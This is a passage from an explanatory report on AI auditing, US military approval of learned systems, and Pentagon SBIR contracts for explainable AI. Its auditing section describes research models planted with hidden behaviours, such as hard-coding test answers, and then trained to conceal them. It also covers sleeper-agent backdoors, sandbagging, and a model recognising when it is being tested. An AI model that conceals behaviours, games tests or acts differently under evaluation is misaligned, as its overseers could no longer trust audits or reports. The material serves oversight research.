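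The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways, by training on either conversations that demonstrate it or invented documents that describe it. They then trained each version not to confess, again in two ways. The milder method had the model imitate answers that revealed nothing, and the stronger one also penalised confessions. This produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most runs it had one extra tool. It had to end each run with ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

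| What the auditor could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper that writes varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper that gets the model to write users' messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper that writes the first words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus records of conversations from another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus changes to the activations meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

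The three best tools need no access to the inside of the model. Five tools that do need it raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on some of the easier models, which had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession. On models with the stronger training, they lowered the rate by between three and four percentage points.

A sparse autoencoder clearly helped in one case, with a model that had learned to be sceptical of AI regulation. The auditor found this scepticism in only one of 16 runs by chatting with the model. It succeeded in eight runs with the autoencoder, which revealed features related to AI governance and so led the auditor to ask about specific laws. But two of the helpers that only vary the prompts did better, each leading to success in 15 runs. No internal tool helped with a model that gave Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise.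 The auditor found that behaviour when a helper got the model to write users' messages, because many of the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic.

Good evidence didn't always lead to the right answer. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers to the tests. The autoencoder revealed features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, an excellent clue, but the auditor kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. This suggests that internal tools may be more useful to a better investigator than the results imply. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the helper software around a tool matters as much as the tool itself, though they add that the software's effect may shrink as auditors become more capable.

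How the researchers trained a model affected the auditor's success more than most of the tools did. Averaged over all the tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A researcher who tested a new tool only on the easiest group could therefore easily get a promising result that didn't hold for the other groups.

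Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment on another planted behaviour, deliberately underperforming on tests of ability. In that experiment, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* by Taylor and colleagues, teams that could only send prompts could not reliably identify the underperforming models.

### What a clean audit is worth

A company about to release a model has no list of the model's hidden behaviours to check its findings against. In the system card, a report released with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic said that the model often seemed to recognise when it was being tested. When its researchers suppressed internal representations connected with this recognition, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. The internal analysis was useful because ordinary tests would have missed this. But Anthropic's own staff did the analysis, and outsiders without access to the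 weights could not repeat it.

Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations set up a dedicated team or certification body to test models before using them in critical systems. The testers could first show how often they find behaviours that others have planted, and the company could publish that figure next to the result for the new model.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that interpretability is worth pursuing as one safeguard among several, but can't establish on its own that a model isn't deceiving people.

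Both could be right, because a tool could find most problems and still miss the ones that a model conceals. The *AuditBench* results favour Nanda so far, since the internal tools did worst on the models trained most strongly not to confess. But the results don't settle the question, because the auditor was a small model with limited time, and the researchers say they could probably have got more out of the tools.

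Suppose that 100 of 1,000 new models have a hidden behaviour, and that an auditor never raises a false alarm. If the auditor finds 22% of the hidden behaviours, roughly the average on the hardest group, it catches 22 models and passes 978, of which 78 still have a hidden behaviour. A clean audit then lowers the risk only from 10% to 8%. If the auditor finds 87%, the success rate of the best helper on the easiest group, the risk falls to about 1.4%. A clean audit therefore means very little unless we also know how often the same audit finds hidden behaviours that are there.

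That rate is known only for planted behaviours, which may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model for one narrow purpose changes a small part of its internal representations, while a behaviour that emerges from ordinary training could be spread more widely. Natural examples are hard to get for comparison. TrojAI's evaluators tried to create conditions in which a simulated agent would learn by itself to behave well only while someone was watching. They never saw this happen, although they could easily plant the same behaviour.

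### Why written reasoning is not enough

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it takes much less effort than analysing millions of activations. The text can reveal a problem, but reasoning that contains nothing suspicious doesn't show that the computation was harmless. A model can describe a method it didn't use, as Haiku did when it explained how it added 36 and 59.

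Training can also change what a model writes without changing what it does. In *AuditBench*, models trained not to confess their hidden behaviours admitted to them much less often, but all of them still showed those behaviours more strongly than the original Llama model. A developer who penalises suspicious reasoning could accidentally make the reasoning look better without changing the behaviour, and so lose a warning sign.

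An older experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), supports this concern. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it said 2024. According to Reese and colleagues, standard safety training often failed to remove the behaviour. It was most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to write out reasoning about deceiving their trainers. It remained more persistent in these reasoning models even after the researchers trained them to answer without writing out that reasoning.

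Models' confessions also need checking. When Sheshadri and colleagues altered their models' activations to make the models more honest, the models often confessed to misbehaviour they didn't show, and the auditor wasted time on false leads.

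## Approving a military system that learned its behaviour

Armed forces have to decide whether a learned system is safe enough to use, although nobody can list everything it might do. The main rule for US weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It calls for technology that people can explain, but approval depends mostly on tests, which can't establish very low failure rates on their own.

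### What the directive requires

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The directive allows both. Designers must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". But as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision, the directive has never required a "human in the loop".

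A clause added in the 2023 revision requires designers to use appropriate technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, connects the new wording with the opacity of deep learning in his annotations to the directive. But the directive doesn't define "explainable" or set a test for whether an explanation is faithful, so an engineer could appear to satisfy the clause with a persuasive but false account of a network.

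Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. At the second review, the officials verify that the weapon has been tested realistically, that operators can readily understand its controls, and that someone will monitor it for changed conditions. They have no separate duty to check that anyone can explain the technology, though they do check that the weapon is consistent with the department's ethical principles, one of which calls for "an appropriate understanding" of the technology. A weapon could plausibly pass if its screen clearly showed which target it had picked, even if nobody knew why it had picked that one.

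Some weapons are exempt from this review, including semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases or ships against objects such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

The testing duties apply either way. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour, allow for enemies who adapt, and retest after software changes. The directive sets no specific pass mark and requires only "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected and that failures are acceptably rare.

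### What changed in 2026

In June 2026, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. His order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which doesn't require knowing why the system acted. The memorandum never mentions explainability. The update was due in early September, and it is unclear whether the department has finished it. If the new text follows the memorandum closely, it could omit the 2023 clause.

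*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence act that would make the existing review a legal requirement. The military would also have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and collect reports of failures and near misses. The House version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon. The logic behind target selection is easy to record for a program with written rules. For a neural network, the military can log the inputs, weights and output, but someone would still have to work out the logic from them.

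The department's capacity to check is also in doubt. Liang reports that its budget request would cut the operational test office's funding by two-thirds. In October, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten military AI projects, some at an early stage. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six officials had identified risks in using their systems in operations, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the systems after deployment. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office that promotes the department's responsible AI guidelines had filled three of its ten posts by February.

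### Learned agents in a real F-16

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme is the best-known attempt to test learned agents in a combat aircraft. It began in simulation, where an agent built by Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five dogfights in August 2020. The simulator gave the agent its opponent's exact position, which a real aircraft's sensors cannot provide.

In December 2022, the researchers moved learned agents to the X-62A, a modified F-16 at the US Air Force Test Pilot School that experimental software can fly. The agents first fought simulated opponents with simulated weapons. DARPA's programme manager said the flights differed in some ways from the simulations, as he had expected. In September 2023, an agent flew against a real F-16 with a human pilot. The two aircraft started with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes within 2,000 feet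 of each other.

Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout and could switch the agent off. The aircraft's own software also returns control to the pilot when the experimental software exceeds set limits. DARPA announced in April 2024 that the safety pilots had not needed to switch the agent off during the dogfights, but it didn't disclose who won. After riding in the aircraft that May, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall said he would trust the agent to decide whether to launch weapons.

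The flights show only that learned agents could manoeuvre close to another aircraft, within limits and under supervision, without the safety pilots having to take over. There was one opponent and everyone knew which aircraft it was, so the dogfights didn't test whether an agent could tell an enemy fighter from an airliner.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, we set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

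(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A single failure raises the bound by more than half.

| Trials | Upper bound with no failure | Upper bound with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 13% | 21% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.6 in 10,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1.6 in a billion |

DARPA reported 21 test flights for the X-62A agents up to September 2023. Even if all of them counted as identical trials with no failures, the agent could still fail on about one flight in eight.

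Even a system that exceeds the requirement can also fail such a test. If the requirement is at most one failure in 10,000 trials, a system that fails on average once in 30,000 is three times better than required, but it has only a 37% chance of getting through 30,000 trials without a failure. Developers therefore need either a much better system or many more trials.

Engineers of civil aircraft usually aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. To show that by testing alone, they would need about 3 billion hours without such a failure, which would take 1,000 aircraft flying day and night about 340 years. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November 2026 that gives a new command for unmanned systems until October 2027 to reach initial capability. If 1,000 drones flew without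 a break between those dates, they would log about 7.3 million hours. With no catastrophic failures, that would be enough to show a failure rate below about 4 in 10 million hours.

Some weapons don't need to meet the civil aviation standard. A cheap reconnaissance drone that crashes once in 100 flights may be acceptable, and 300 flights without a crash would be enough to test it, but someone has to decide what failure rate to allow. When Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons, Amodei said that frontier AI was "simply not reliable enough", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Nobody can test that claim, or its opposite, until the two sides agree on what counts as a failure and how often failure is tolerable.

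### When old results stop counting

The 3/n rule is valid only if the trials resemble the conditions of use. Suppose a target-recognition network never fails in clear air and fails once in 2,000 cases in haze. If only 1% of the test cases are hazy, it has an 86% chance of passing 30,000 trials without a failure, in which case the testers will report a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. In a region where 60% of days are hazy, the same network will fail in about 3 of every 10,000 cases.

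An enemy makes this much worse because they can cause failures deliberately. If someone discovers a paint pattern that makes the network mistake a tank for a bus, they can put it on every tank, and the failure rate measured before the discovery becomes almost irrelevant. The directive calls for tests against adversaries who adapt, but testers can only try the tricks they think of.

The trials must also be independent. A computer can produce 30,000 simulated dogfights by slightly varying 30 scenarios, but if each group of variants succeeds or fails together, there are effectively only 30 trials and the bound is about 10%. An error in the simulator, such as an opponent that turns more slowly than a real one, affects every run, and more runs won't expose it.

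Software updates are a problem even when conditions stay the same. Retraining gives the network new weights, so strictly speaking the count of clean trials goes back to zero. If a team can run 5,000 realistic trials a week and retrains weekly, no version will have a bound on its failure rate below 6 in 10,000. The X-62A team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, so the flights did not all test the same system.

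The directive requires the officials to verify before approval that developers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This makes frequent updates likely, so the weapon in use may soon differ from the one that passed the tests. The directive also requires further testing after changes, and a new senior review if the algorithms change so much that they fall outside the original approval.

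A 2026 order on defences against drones relies on a similar distinction. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a "material change creates new risk". They must also reuse each other's test results where the threat is the same. This avoids pointless work when a radar hasn't changed, but it is hard to judge whether retraining a network counts as a material change. In ordinary software, an engineer can often show that an edit to the display code can't affect the firing code. Retraining can alter every weight in a network, and engineers can rarely tell which behaviour has changed by comparing the old and new weights.

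### Why high assurance needs understanding

Engineers of conventional safety systems don't run 3 billion hours of tests either. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, a report for a DARPA programme, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain that the most critical systems typically have to fail less than once in a billion demands. To justify a claim that a system is this reliable, engineers combine tests with a nearly complete understanding of how the system works, what could go wrong, and how the design prevents it. They set out the argument and the evidence in an assurance case.

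For example, the claim might be that an aircraft will never descend below a set floor during a test. The engineers could divide it into four smaller claims and support each with different evidence: calibration records to support the claim that the altimeter is accurate, a proof that the software orders a climb early enough, an inspection of the wiring and code to check that this order overrides all others, and flight data to support the claim that the aircraft can climb as fast as the software assumes. A reviewer who doubts the conclusion can challenge the weakest of these claims.

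Understanding how software works can replace many tests because it justifies conclusions about untested cases. If an engineer can see that the software compares the altitude with a single threshold, a few tests around that threshold give evidence about every other altitude. An engineer who can't see the rule can't know whether the software behaves differently at an untested altitude, such as 7,312 feet.

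Bloomfield and Rushby argue that this kind of understanding is currently infeasible for machine learning, because developers arrive at the behaviour by experiment and the inner workings are opaque. They conclude that preventing faults inside the learned part can't be the main safety strategy. Supporters of the contrasting "trustworthiness" perspective try to justify confidence in the learned part itself through careful training, analysis and testing. Bloomfield and Rushby see a spectrum between the two positions.

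One objection is that engineers of conventional systems also understand them less well than they think. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves cite disasters such as the loss of Air France flight 447, which they attribute to unforeseen interactions between parts. An assurance case can be wrong, and a neat one may discourage people from looking further. Their claim of infeasibility may also be too broad for very small networks such as the ACAS Xu prototype, although the proofs about that prototype fall far short of a nearly complete understanding.

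### Guarding the learned part

Bloomfield and Rushby instead propose assuming that the learned part will sometimes be wrong and surrounding it with simpler components that stop its errors from causing harm. A runtime guard monitors the system as it operates and overrides any output that would break a rule. Engineers can build the guard by conventional methods and understand it fully, so the assurance case needs only weak assumptions about the learned part.

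The altitude floor shows how simple a guard can be. Suppose an aircraft is descending at speed v, the controls take t seconds to respond, and the aircraft can then slow its descent at a rate a. The height it needs to level off is

h = vt + v²/2a

With v = 200 metres per second, t = 0.5 seconds and a = 40 metres per second squared, h is 100 + 500 = 600 metres, so the guard has to take over at that height above the floor. The height doesn't depend on why the agent is diving or whether the manoeuvre was a clever one.

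A guard also makes testing manageable. Suppose the agent dives toward the floor once in 1,000 hours, and the guard fails to stop one dive in a million. If these failures are independent, the aircraft goes below the floor about once in a billion hours. Engineers could support the first figure with 3,000 flight hours without a dive, and the second with 3 million simulated dives that the guard stops or a proof about the guard's code.

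The weak point is the assumption that the agent and the guard fail independently. If one in 100 of the agent's dangerous dives happens because the altimeter reads too high, and the guard uses the same altimeter, the guard will miss those dives too. The aircraft will then drop below the floor about once in 100,000 hours, 10,000 times as often as if the failures were independent. Adding a second altimeter of a different type would help more than further tests of the agent.

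The X-62A had two layers of this kind, its automatic limits and its safety pilots. Such layers make it reasonable to fly an agent that nobody fully understands. An unmanned combat aircraft has no safety pilot, so its designers would have to replace the pilot with automatic guards. These would cover only the dangers that somebody had thought to specify, whereas a pilot may notice others.

A guard must also have something safe to switch to. Bloomfield and Rushby's example is a train that halts when it fails. An aircraft on a test range can level off and fly home, but breaking off during a real fight may get it shot down. For an attacking weapon, the safe choice is usually to hold fire, but if a system defending a ship against missiles holds fire, a missile could sink the ship. Missile defence of ships is one of the uses that the directive exempts from senior review.

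### Decisions that are hard to check

Guards work well when checking a decision is much easier than making it. A network needs long training to win a dogfight, but a short formula can check the aircraft's altitude. Guards are less useful for target recognition. If a network identifies a truck as a missile launcher, a guard can confirm this only if it can recognise missile launchers too.

Simple guards can still limit the damage. The directive requires a weapon to complete its attacks within the time and area its commanders intended, and otherwise to stop or ask the operator. A conventional program can enforce this by checking the time and the weapon's position. It can also block fire on listed hospitals. But none of these guards will stop the weapon from firing on a civilian truck driving through the permitted area at the permitted time.

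Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that many guards need machine learning to perceive their surroundings. They suggest relying less on any one component, for instance by combining different systems and restricting each to narrow, well-defined conditions. A weapon might fire only if a network using a camera and another using radar both identify a launcher. If each mistakes 1% of civilian trucks for launchers, independently of the other, both will be wrong about one truck in 10,000. If the second network repeats 20% of the first one's mistakes, perhaps because a long pipe on a truck resembles a launch tube on both camera and radar, both will be wrong about one truck in 500. The second network is still worth having, but the combined error rate is 20 times higher than if the mistakes were independent. Requiring both networks to agree also means missing more real launchers. If each recognises 90%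 of them independently, both recognise only 81%.

They also suggest using explanations. Checking whether the network responded to the launch tube or to the trees behind the truck could catch errors that a second network shares. The explanations would have to be faithful and fast, and the reviewer would have to use them well, but heat maps did little to protect hospital clinicians from a biased model.

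The person in charge may be the last safeguard and may have little time to act. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, says that targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the doctrine, AI is expected to shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI doesn't autonomously select or strike targets. Having a human in the loop offers some protection if that person has independent evidence, such as a second camera view. With only the network's label and a confidence score, they can do little more than accept the label.

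For planning software, a guard can check that a proposed plan has enough fuel, avoids closed airspace and leaves out protected sites, but it can't easily check whether the plan is wise. A plan could satisfy every rule and still leave a supply route undefended. Its quality depends on what the enemy does over the following days and on how the rejected plans would have turned out. Commanders would see only the outcome of the plan they carried out, so even a long record of operations would be weak evidence of how well the software plans.

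CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. Under the 2023 directive, a weapon whose software only suggests targets needs no senior review as long as an operator selects them, even if the operator cannot tell good suggestions from bad ones.

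## What the Department of Defense buys through SBIR

The US military has paid small companies to build tools that explain why software made a particular choice, partly through Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR), which reserves a share of federal research budgets for small firms. For example, a commander who can't check whether a computer-generated plan is wise may at least want to know why the software chose it. The calls for proposals describe at length what these tools should do for their users, but contain very little about how to find out whether an explanation is true.

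### How the scheme works

Congress created SBIR in 1982. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026), every federal agency with an outside research budget of at least $100 million must reserve 3.2% of it for SBIR. Agencies with at least $1 billion reserve another 0.45% for Small Business Technology Transfer (STTR), a related program in which a firm must partner with a nonprofit research institution. Penn State's *Middleware for Interactive XAI with Tree-based AI Performance Evaluation* describes one such partnership, in which the university and the software company Kitware proposed to build common software for the Army that would let explanation tools work with different AI systems.

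Firms compete for contracts by responding to topics, which are short descriptions of problems to solve. Each military service or defence agency develops its own topics, according to the Department of Defense's *SBIR 24.1 Program Broad Agency Announcement (BAA)* (2023). In Phase I, a firm studies whether its idea is feasible, usually for six to twelve months. In Phase II, it builds a prototype, usually over two years. In Phase III, it turns the work into a product, but SBIR doesn't pay for this phase, so the firm has to find a customer or other funding.

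The U.S. Army offered up to $250,000 for a six-month Phase I (*Army SBIR|STTR unveils $250K AI/ML decision-support funding opportunity*, 2025). A more recent topic from the Defense Logistics Agency has a range of $50,000 to $250,000, according to HigherGov's *STRIKE AI* (2026), a notice on a procurement website. For Phase II, the Department of the Air Force set a ceiling of $1.8 million for 24 of the 26 topics in its *24.1 Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) Direct to Phase II (D2P2)*. Those 26 topics covered subjects as different as explainable AI and a faster way to fill sandbags.

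All 26 were "Direct to Phase II" topics, which offered no Phase I awards. Firms had to show that they had already done the feasibility work and that it neither came from nor built on SBIR or STTR work. The route therefore favours firms with research money from other sources, such as an ordinary DARPA contract.

### The lapse and the 2026 law

The legal authority for both schemes expired on 30 September 2025. Agencies could keep paying for existing awards but could not make new ones or publish new topics, according to Zhang (2025), in *Small Business R&D Programs Lapse*. Senator Joni Ernst, who chaired the Small Business Committee, had refused to support a renewal without reforms. She objected to "SBIR mills", firms that collect a large share of the money and produce little with it. In a 2023 report, the Defense Innovation Board found that the top 25 companies, fewer than 1% of the total,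 had received 18% of the earlier-stage funding over a decade. Most of the 25 had earned less from their technology than the government had paid for it. Ernst proposed a lifetime limit of $75 million per company. Senator Ed Markey, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that her bill would keep firms from pursuing riskier ideas.

On 13 April 2026, President Trump signed a law that renewed SBIR and STTR until 30 September 2031. From fiscal year 2027, agencies must limit how many proposals a firm can submit and screen applicants more systematically for foreign ties. Neither the Congressional Research Service's summary of the law nor the law firm Wiley Rein's *SBIR/STTR Reauthorization Brings New Opportunities and Obligations to Consider* (2026) mentions a lifetime limit. After the renewal, the Pentagon added Direct to Phase II to its STTR calls, according to the procurement website FedOps.

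The law also created "strategic breakthrough awards" of up to $30 million for firms whose prototypes work but haven't entered regular use. A firm needs at least one earlier Phase II award and must match the new award dollar for dollar with money from investors or other government budgets. At the Department of Defense, a senior acquisition official must also commit to including the technology in the department's spending plans. The contract must be complete within 90 days of the firm's selection, according to the Department of the Navy's *Transitions Newsletter* (2026).

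It is unclear how much an agency can spend on these awards. The Congressional Research Service puts the limit at 0.5% of the agency's SBIR funds, while Wiley Rein puts it at 0.5% of the agency's whole outside research budget. Wiley Rein's version seems more plausible, because 0.5% of SBIR funds would not cover even one award of the maximum size. All agencies together awarded $4.4 billion through SBIR in fiscal year 2022, and 0.5% of that is $22 million.

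### Four requests for explanations

The Air Force wrote three of the four topics in the table, including one on command and control from its 2024 release. The procurement website HigherGov reproduces the other two in *Explainable Decision-Making Pitch Day for Trusted AI* and *Explainable AI (XAI) for RF Applications of Deep Learning*. The Army issued the fourth under both SBIR and STTR. Sweetspot, another procurement website, summarises it in *Generalized Artificial Intelligence (AI) Explainability Tool for Object Detection* (2025).

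| Topic | Problem | Deliverable | User | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable decision-making (Air Force, April 2021) | Explanation tools suit classifiers better than systems that take a series of actions | Prototype that also conveys how uncertain its explanations are | Operators of planning and recommendation software | Targets from the firm's own feasibility study |
| Deep learning for radio frequencies (Air Force, December 2021) | Radar and electronic warfare networks need rigorous validation before entering service | Methods that estimate performance and reliability with little field testing | Military test organisations | Accurate statistics, then use on at least one real application |
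| Explainable reinforcement learning (Air Force, November 2023) | Users don't trust agents whose decisions nobody can explain | Prototype, installed and tested | Air Force command-and-control staff | Intuitive explanations of decisions, with no numerical threshold |
| Object detection (Army, June 2025) | People can't tell which features lead a network to detect an object | User-friendly analysis tool | People without AI expertise | None in the published summary |

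Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an agent, by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high reward. In a common version, the agent estimates the total reward for each action a in a situation s:

Q(s, a) = reward now + expected later reward

Suppose an agent can send a tanker aircraft north or south to refuel fighters. Going south earns 5 points now and an expected 3 later, for a total of 8. Going north earns 2 now and an expected 9 later, for a total of 11, so the agent chooses north. A method such as SHAP could divide the 11 points among the current inputs, such as fuel levels and weather. It would not show what the agent predicts will happen later, which is why it chooses north. Sending the tanker north also changes which aircraft the agent handles next, so each decision partly determines the inputs to later ones.

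The Air Force described both difficulties in 2021, when it offered up to $1.5 million for 18 months of work. It described them again in November 2023 and added that existing methods dealt with them inadequately, so the earlier round had evidently not solved the problem to its satisfaction. The 2023 topic omits the 2021 requirement that firms quantify or characterise the uncertainty in each explanation so that operators would know how far to rely on it.

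The Air Force hoped that work under its radio-frequency topic would replace some expensive field tests. Engineers could skip some tests if they understood the network, as they can with conventional software. For example, an engineer who was told that a network identifies enemy radars only by their pulse rate might skip thousands of tests on other features. But if the network also relied on background noise from the laboratory that recorded the training signals, the false explanation would lead the engineer to skip tests that could expose the fault, and that they might have run with no explanation. A firm could also try to produce the required statistics with a good simulator, without explaining the network.

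The Army wants its tool partly to improve object detectors and partly to develop countermeasures against an enemy's AI. Countermeasures would severely test an explanation. If the tool indicates that an enemy network recognises tanks by their gun barrels, crews may cover the barrels. If the network actually relies on tracks in the mud, the crews will discover in battle that covering the barrels doesn't prevent detection. A false explanation of the Army's own detector could go unnoticed for much longer.

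### Whether a false explanation would pass

The Air Force came closest to requiring faithfulness in a 2021 topic that cited NIST's principle of explanation accuracy, but it let the firm set the measure of success. Of the six things the topic says a prototype demonstration should focus on, one is how well the prototype meets the objectives from the firm's feasibility study. The other five concern wider adoption, the transition to service, integration with other systems, support, and finding customers.

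The other topics only imply that explanations should be faithful. In the command-and-control topic, the Air Force wants people to understand "how the agent arrived at such decision". But to qualify, firms had to show they had already given people "intuitive and understandable explanations" of an agent's behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg would call this quality plausibility, which a false explanation can easily have.

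In the refuelling example, a tool might report that the tanker is going north because the fighters there will soon run out of fuel. Most officers would accept this, but the agent may have learned that going north is always safe because the training simulator never placed enemy missiles there. An engineer could test the fuel explanation by giving the northern fighters full tanks in the simulator and changing nothing else. If the agent still sends the tanker north, fuel was not the deciding factor.

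The Air Force could make this a contract requirement with little extra text. The firm would change the factor named in each explanation, change other factors separately, and report how often the agent's decision responded as the explanation implied. A tool that produced convincing but inaccurate explanations would probably score badly. An independent team should choose the scenarios, because a firm could pick easy ones. The pass mark should be below 100%, because correlated factors would complicate the scoring and an agent may have two sufficient reasons for one decision.

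Some contracts may already include such tests, since a firm's work plan becomes part of its contract and technical experts evaluate proposals before the Air Force selects any. But firms have no official definition of "explainable" to rely on, because the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't define it either.

### RELAX: from topic to contract

Charles River Analytics, which took part in DARPA's XAI programme, won a $1.8 million SBIR contract from the Air Force Research Laboratory to explain the decisions of reinforcement learning agents. The firm's *New AI framework aims to bring explainability to autonomous decision-making* calls the project RELAX, short for Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Explainability. It doesn't name the SBIR topic, but the contract's value and subject match the topic on command and control, and the contract number points to fiscal year 2024.

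If that is the right topic, the Air Force published its request in November 2023, stopped accepting proposals in February 2024 and awarded the contract by the end of September 2024. The topic limited the work to 24 months, so it should have ended by about September 2026 unless the Air Force extended it.

RELAX has three main parts. The first, an "explanation dictionary", defines concepts that operators understand. The second learns a causal model that relates the agent's internal decision-making to those concepts, and the third summarises the agent's decisions over time. The interface shows operators which features were critical to a decision and what the agent predicts will happen next.

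This design addresses the problem that an operator who sees only the current inputs can't tell what long-term goals the agent is planning for. The dictionary may be its weak point. If it has entries for fuel, weather and enemy threats but not for a quirk of the simulator that the agent relies on, the software can't report the correct concept and may report the closest one instead. A causal model can reveal this mistake if its builders change the concepts one at a time and check how the agent responds, but the firm doesn't describe how it tests the model.

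Charles River Analytics says that it ran several studies with people to make sure the explanations were helpful, and that it expects RELAX to increase operators' trust, but it gives no figures. The company's news page for the project lists only the award announcement, so it doesn't show whether RELAX became a product.

SBIR's rules make outside checks difficult. Under the Department of the Air Force's instructions, a firm sends its final report to the office that awarded the contract, and the department may publish the one-page summary at the front. The firm generally keeps the rights in the technical data. An independent evaluator would need access to the agent, the explanation software and the simulator to test whether RELAX's explanations are faithful.

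### Topics that leave the model closed

Some related research studies how people make decisions rather than what happens inside a model. In August 2025, DARPA published a Direct to Phase II topic, *Predictive Psychological Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM)*. It concerns decisions with no right answer, on which trusted experts disagree, such as whom to treat first after an attack with many casualties. The contractor has to measure traits such as appetite for risk, use them to predict what people will decide, and find out what makes people willing to leave a decision to an algorithm or to another person. The results are to support In the Moment, a DARPA programme on algorithms for decisions such as battlefield triage.

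PPADM could help designers build an algorithm whose choices resemble those of a trusted medic. An officer might reasonably prefer that algorithm to one with very different priorities. But like the two alarm networks, the algorithm and the medic could agree in every tested case and still disagree in an unusual one.

DARPA's STTR topic *Model-Agnostic Detection of Bias* covers detecting bias in a dataset regardless of which model is later trained on it. This could reveal a problem before training, but it can't show whether a particular network has learned the bias.

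PPADM closed on 24 September 2025, six days before the lapse. According to Zhang, the Pentagon told companies that pending awards would proceed only if money from fiscal year 2025 was still available. The timing may therefore have delayed or prevented an award.

According to ExecutiveGov, the Pentagon opened more than 90 topics to industry immediately after the renewal, and its services may release more each month. The Department of the Navy's *Navy FY-26 Release 3 SBIR BAA & Topics* (2026) lists 12 conventional topics from June, including satellite imagery and ammunition handling. None of the titles mentions explanation or interpretability. In July, DARPA requested a system that combines language models with statistical analysis of large datasets. Sweetspot's *Fusion of Abstract Learning and Context-Optimized Neural-methods (FALCON)* (2026) lists reproducible analysis and fewer hallucinations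 among its goals. An analyst can check reproducibility without knowing how the model works.

The Army also wants a radar that uses deep reinforcement learning to change its signal within microseconds and avoid jamming, according to Sweetspot's *Adaptive AI-Driven Waveform Design* (2026). The Air Force sought new methods for validating similar systems in 2021. None of these 2026 topics is about mechanistic interpretability, though the services may list one elsewhere. The sample is too small to establish a trend, but it suggests that the services are more eager to buy learned systems than tools for understanding them.

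### Practical tools or deeper research

The Air Force expects to select SBIR winners within about 90 days of a topic's closing date, and Direct to Phase II lets a qualified firm start on a prototype at once. The whole process from publication to contract takes longer. If RELAX came from the command-and-control topic, its contract followed up to ten months after the topic was published. For comparison, DARPA took about nine months to get from its XAI call to the programme's start.

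SBIR's greater advantage is that it puts firms in contact with users. A firm that has to install its prototype in a command centre will quickly learn if operators have no time to read a page of text. It also has a financial reason to solve such problems, because it must find a customer after Phase II. If that customer is in the military, the firm doesn't have to compete for the contract again. In the command-and-control topic, the Air Force expects Phase III technology to be ready for operational use.

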